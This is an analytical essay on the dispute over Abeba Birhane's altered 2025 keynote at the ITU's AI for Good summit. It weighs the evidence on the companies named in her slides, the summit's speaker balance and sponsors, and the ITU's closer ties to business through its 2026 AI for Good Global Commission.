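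Google and Amazon supply cloud services to the Israeli government through Project Nimbus, a 2021 contract worth about $1.2 billion. When Israel's finance ministry announced the contract, it said the defence establishment would be among the users. Google says the contract is not aimed at sensitive or classified military work involving weapons or intelligence. In October 2025 *The Guardian* and its partners reported that the terms forbid both companies from restricting Israel's use of their services, even if that use breaks their usual rules. If that is correct, neither company could easily do what Microsoft did.

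Palantir's partnership with Israel's defence ministry was already public. The company agreed in January 2024 to support what one of its executives called "war-related missions", though it denies involvement in two AI systems that the Israeli military reportedly used to select targets. The evidence against Cisco is much weaker. The Associated Press named it as a supplier of server farms or data centres to the Israeli military, which establishes a business relationship but reveals little about how the military used the equipment.

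All five companies therefore had documented links to the Israeli state or military. Whether they enabled war crimes is harder to establish, because it depends on what the military did with each service and what the company knew. Putting the five logos under one slogan obscured large differences between them. The organisers had some reason to worry about that, but they could have asked her for a source for each company.

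The slide on Meta concerned its use of torrents to obtain books for training AI. Court filings that became public in early 2025 showed that Meta had downloaded more than 80 terabytes of data from pirate libraries. Birhane described this as illegal, which went further than the courts had. The law was unsettled, and the word "alleged" would have made the slide accurate. On 25 June 2025, about a week before she says she submitted her slides, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that Meta's copying of thirteen authors' books for training was fair use, largely because the authors had offered little evidence of harm to their market. He did not rule on their separate claim that Meta had illegally shared books with other users while downloading them. Two days earlier, in a case against Anthropic, Judge William Alsup had decided that building a permanent library of pirated books was not fair use. Anthropic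 later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle that case.

### The full version at MozFest

Birhane gave the uncut talk in November 2025 at MozFest in Barcelona. Nabiha Syed, who runs the Mozilla Foundation, had read about the dispute and invited her to give it without restrictions. Birhane kept the structure she had designed for the ITU's audience, which centred on the UN's development goals, and argued that AI was worsening several of the problems those goals address. This time she could also talk openly about Gaza and about Israel's contracts with Google and Microsoft.

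She said on Computer Says Maybe that she went on stage in Geneva in a keffiyeh, the scarf associated with the Palestinian cause, and watched some people leave, although others applauded loudly at the end. She said she felt relaxed at MozFest, among people who would understand her even if they disagreed. The MozFest crowd was easier, and probably included few of the officials and executives she had gone to Geneva to reach.

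## The argument over the summit's independence, July 2025 to December 2026

Birhane's criticism went beyond the loss of some slides that morning. In her blog post she accused the ITU and the organisers of putting the interests of big technology companies and sponsors first, and on Computer Says Maybe she described the agency as "completely captured". She was alleging corporate capture, in which a public body comes to serve the companies it deals with, and her main evidence was a count of speakers.

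### The speaker count

Birhane counted 82 speakers on Centre Stage, using affiliations on the summit's website. Of these, 37 (45.1%) came from industry, five (6.1%) from academia and three (3.7%) from civil society. Judging by the names in the ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit 2025 Speakers*, many of the other 37 were politicians, UN officials and artists.

The count supports a modest version of her complaint. Companies outnumbered academics and campaigners combined by more than four to one. They also had a bigger share of the stage than of the audience. According to the ITU's 2025 sponsorship brochure, 28% of attendees at the previous year's summit came from industry and start-ups, 14% from academia and 9% from non-profits. The years and categories don't match exactly, but the gap is large.

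It is less clear how well the count represents the whole summit. The ITU told member states in a briefing that the 2025 summit had over 800 speakers in 280 sessions, so Birhane's 82 were about a tenth of the total. Her figure for academia also looks low, because the ITU's programme for the governance day alone lists at least seven academics, from universities including Tsinghua, Berkeley, Oxford and ETH Zurich. She may have counted only the two days of general talks, or put some of these academics in another category.

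The "industry" category is also mixed, as it included speakers from Amazon and Salesforce, but also from Deloitte, Universal Music and several small start-ups from developing countries. A start-up founder with a health app and a Microsoft executive both count as industry, but they have little in common where capture is concerned. It is also impossible to tell from a head count who chose the speakers, or whether anyone told them what to say.

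Others repeated the figure without these limits. In *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, Alanoca and Okolo (2026) wrote that almost half of the 2025 speakers came from "tech companies". Birhane had counted speakers on only one stage, and had included those from all industries. She had herself blurred the difference between tech and industry on the podcast, where she said that about half of the main-stage speakers came "from big tech, from industry". Alanoca and Okolo also wrote that the organisers had censored her on topics such as AI's impact on society, but by her own account the organisers left that part of the talk alone.

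### Who sponsored the summit

Sponsorship is more direct evidence of a company's interest than the number of speakers. ITU's *AI agents for good?* (2025), a February press release, lists the summit's backers for that year. Microsoft was the only sponsor at the top rank, Diamond. The two Gold sponsors were government ministries from South Korea and Japan. Cisco and the Geneva Academy of International Humanitarian Law and Human Rights were networking and session partners.

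At least two of the five companies on Birhane's contested slide therefore had a financial relationship with the event. The table compares that list with the one the ITU (2026) published in June 2026.

| Company on the slide | February 2025 list | June 2026 list |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Diamond sponsor | Diamond sponsor and session partner |
| Cisco | Networking and session partner | Session partner |
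| Amazon | Not listed | Gold sponsor and networking partner, through Amazon Web Services |
| Google | Not listed | Networking partner |
| Palantir | Not listed | Not listed |

The February 2025 list came out five months before the summit, and companies often sign up late. In 2026, Amazon Web Services was not on a list the ITU published in March but was a Gold sponsor by June. Amazon and Google could also have joined after February in 2025. Still, Birhane was wrong when she said on the podcast that all of the summit's sponsors are big technology companies. Of the four companies whose logos she said the organisers were protecting as sponsors, only Microsoft is on the 2025 list.

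According to the ITU's brochure, a Diamond sponsorship package cost 250,000 Swiss francs and included a showcase on Centre Stage, a second presentation on a smaller stage, a welcome address at the speakers' reception and a seat at a lunch with UN leaders. The ITU was therefore selling some of the time on its main stage, and some of the 37 industry speakers may have been there because their employers had paid. I think this is the most awkward fact for the ITU in the argument about capture.

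### Sponsors or member states

The ITU has never publicly given a reason for the demands or pointed to a rule that Birhane broke. Its reply to Coda Story contained no reason, and its closing press release for the 2025 summit did not mention the dispute. The brochure's one restriction on content is that companies paying 20,000 francs to hold a side event the day before the summit must have the event's content approved by the ITU in advance. The motive therefore has to be inferred from what the organisers objected to.

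Protecting sponsors could explain why the organisers objected to Microsoft's logo, but not their other objections. Microsoft had bought the most expensive package, and its logo was about to appear on a UN stage under a slogan about war crimes. Neither Palantir nor Meta appears on either list, so this doesn't explain the objections to Palantir's logo or the slide about Meta. It also doesn't explain why the organisers wanted the words Gaza, Palestine and Israel removed, since removing them didn't help Microsoft as long as its logo stayed on screen.

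A looser version of the theory explains more of the removals. An agency that hopes to sell more sponsorships has reason to avoid offending any large technology company, and Amazon and Google were both paying partners a year later. That would explain why most of the corporate material was removed, but still not why the place names were.

The other obvious explanation is that a UN agency did not want to accuse a member state. Israel belongs to the ITU, and so does its closest ally, the United States, which imposed sanctions on Albanese the day after Birhane's talk. ITU staff answer to governments, and a slide about genocide on the agency's main stage could easily have brought a complaint from an ambassador. This would explain the removal of the place names and the change from "genocide" to "war crimes", but not the removal of the material on Meta's file-sharing, which has nothing to do with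 any state.

Both motives may have been at work, but a simpler possibility is that the organisers feared complaints from anyone, whether a government, a sponsor or a company's lawyers. Everything they objected to either accused an identifiable party of serious wrongdoing or helped the audience to identify one. This explanation also fits their odd suggestion that Birhane add hundreds of other logos, since organisers acting for sponsors would hardly have wanted more companies on the slide.

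General caution would be a less sinister motive than capture, but it is not a full defence. UN bodies sometimes name companies. In 2020 the UN human rights office published a list of 112 businesses with activities in Israeli settlements, although the Human Rights Council had mandated it to do so. A rule against accusing anyone by name also mostly benefits those whose conduct most warrants criticism, whatever the organisers intended.

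### The case for the summit

The ITU defends working with companies by arguing that nobody can govern AI without the people who build it. "No single stakeholder can shape the future of AI alone," Secretary-General Bogdan-Martin (2026) said in *Together for AI for Good*, her keynote at the 2026 summit. Sponsors also help pay for the summit, which in 2025 was free for anyone with a general pass. The UN was short of money that summer. The edition of Jefford's newsletter that covered Birhane's complaint also reported that funding cuts would stop the UN's human rights chief from delivering 15 reports.

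The organisers can also point out that they let Birhane speak, when an agency captured by the industry could have stopped her. Whittaker then spent half an hour criticising AI agents, one of the industry's main new products. According to Digital Watch's report of the session, she said an agent asked to book a restaurant would need access to the user's calendar, credit card, browser and messages. She also said agents were partly a marketing strategy for an industry that has struggled to turn a profit on expensive systems.

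The 2026 programme also included plenty of critics. The ITU advertised talks by Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate; Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology; and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Roman Yampolskiy, who have all warned that advanced AI could escape human control. Bogdan-Martin raised that danger in her keynote, along with AI's electricity use and job losses.

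This is good evidence that the summit tolerates criticism of AI, but weaker evidence about Birhane's complaint, because speakers who warn about superintelligence or insecure software aren't accusing a sponsor of helping an army commit crimes. A better test would be whether a speaker could make that accusation from the main stage, naming those accused, without meeting any objection beforehand. Birhane told Goudarzi that she was very unlikely to be invited again, and she was not among the featured speakers the ITU announced in June 2026.

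### Criticism in 2026

In an interview with the AI Now Institute, published ahead of India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Birhane went beyond criticising the ITU's summit and said she would favour abandoning the term "AI for social good" entirely. Two years earlier, she had still allowed for a true version of it. She argued that small community projects often do useful work without the label, while large companies use it to deflect criticism. She also wanted governments to demand sound evidence of benefits before they adopt AI systems, and complained that summits rarely discuss whether such evidence exists. Requiring evidence would be easier for the ITU than dropping its sponsors, since it could ask every exhibitor for results.

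The ITU instead moved closer to business. On 1 July 2026, Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026) reported that the agency was setting up an AI for Good Global Commission of executives and political leaders. Its co-chairs are Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Paul Kagame, Rwanda's president, whom human rights groups have long accused of repression. Bogdan-Martin is vice-chair. Benioff had appeared on the summit's Centre Stage in 2025, a few hours after Birhane.

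The Commission began with 44 members, according to Compare the Cloud's *ITU and Salesforce unite 44 world leaders in new AI commission*. They include the presidents of Estonia and Iceland and the chief executives of Accenture, Qualcomm, Vodafone, FedEx and the AI developer Cohere. Common Dreams reported that Amazon and Google also have representatives on it. The ITU had a precedent in the Broadband Commission, which it ran with UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. That commission brought companies and governments together to set targets for internet access.

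On 9 July, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) published its *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin*, in which over 45 organisations and experts objected to the Commission's membership. The signatories included the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Committee to Protect Journalists and David Kaye, a former UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression. They were concerned about the "apparent absence of meaningful civil society and academic representation" and asked for independent members from civil society and academia, a permanent way for outside experts to contribute, and an explanation of how the Commission relates to the UN's other AI bodies.

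The letter is much friendlier than Birhane's blog post. Its signatories praised the ITU's record of working with civil society, asked for a meeting and did not mention Gaza, sponsors or the events of 2025. That makes their criticism harder to dismiss as hostility to the agency. They also found the same imbalance that Birhane had counted on Centre Stage, this time in a body meant to offer advice on AI year-round.

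The closest thing to an answer to the signatories is on the AI for Good Global Commission's website. The Commission says it brings together leaders from government, business, civil society and international institutions, and promises that new commissioners will broaden its "stakeholder perspectives". That promise could allow the change the signatories wanted, but it does not commit the ITU to a number of seats or a date.

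The Commission held its first meeting on 8 July 2026, exactly a year after Birhane's keynote. The same day, activists linked to the BDS movement interrupted a talk by Amazon's Werner Vogels. Two of them held a sign reading "No Tech for Apartheid" on stage, while others in the audience chanted against Project Nimbus, the cloud contract that Amazon and Google have with Israel. One man asked Vogels how he slept at night. Vogels left the stage and security guards removed the man, who asked why they had put him in a chokehold.

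These details come from Common Dreams, a progressive outlet that sided with the protesters. Most conferences would remove people who take over a stage, so the removal is weak evidence about the ITU's independence. The protester went beyond the public evidence when he said that Project Nimbus had developed Lavender, a system the Israeli military has reportedly used to identify targets. But he was making much the same accusation against Amazon that Birhane, an invited speaker, had tried to make in her slides.

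Birhane took her criticism to a separate event on 15 July, apparently also in 2026. Access Now, a digital rights group, advertised it in *Not AI for Good* as a civil society answer to the summit, with an hour's discussion of the UN's partnerships with technology companies and those companies' growing role as military contractors. The other speakers included Luc Dockendorf, Luxembourg's ambassador for cybersecurity and digitalisation.

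In 2026 the ITU began charging for entry to the summit, but kept it free for civil society organisations, member states, UN agencies and under-18s. Free entry may help campaigners to attend, though it gives them no say over the programme. The sponsor list also grew, and by June it had six Diamond sponsors, including Microsoft and three state-owned Chinese telecoms companies. Because China is an ITU member state, pleasing those three companies can also mean pleasing a member state.

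### The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The ITU's independence matters more now because the agency has a role in governments' discussions of AI rules. On 6 and 7 July 2026 it helped run the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum set up by the UN General Assembly. Leaders from more than 160 countries took part, Bogdan-Martin said. The Dialogue met at Palexpo, where the summit's main stage opened the next morning, so ministers could discuss limits on AI companies and visit those companies' stands a day later. The ITU presented the two events as parts of a single "Geneva Digital Week".

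The ITU does not control the Dialogue. It shares the secretariat with UNESCO and the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and the General Assembly sets its mandate. The civil society groups that objected to the Commission's membership thanked the Dialogue's co-chairs and the UN bodies behind it, including the ITU, for their efforts to include them. One signatory, the Association for Progressive Communications, had given a keynote at the Dialogue (Chima, 2026, *APC's keynote address at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026*).

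The ITU therefore drew praise for one body and complaints about another in the same week, which counts against its being completely captured. More likely, it includes critics when governments have told it to, and turns to executives and heads of state when it can choose its own partners. If so, written rules on membership and speakers would do more good than a change of attitude among its leaders.

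Even then, the agency would answer to governments. At the 2026 summit, an interviewer asked Annalena Baerbock, president of the General Assembly, how the UN could give poorer countries more than "a performative seat at the table". She first noted that the UN is "always the sum of 193 member states" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*).

The separate series of government AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 will move from Delhi to Geneva in 2027. Alanoca and Okolo want the organisers to involve civil society in designing the agenda, and to stop scheduling critics on the last day in a distant room.
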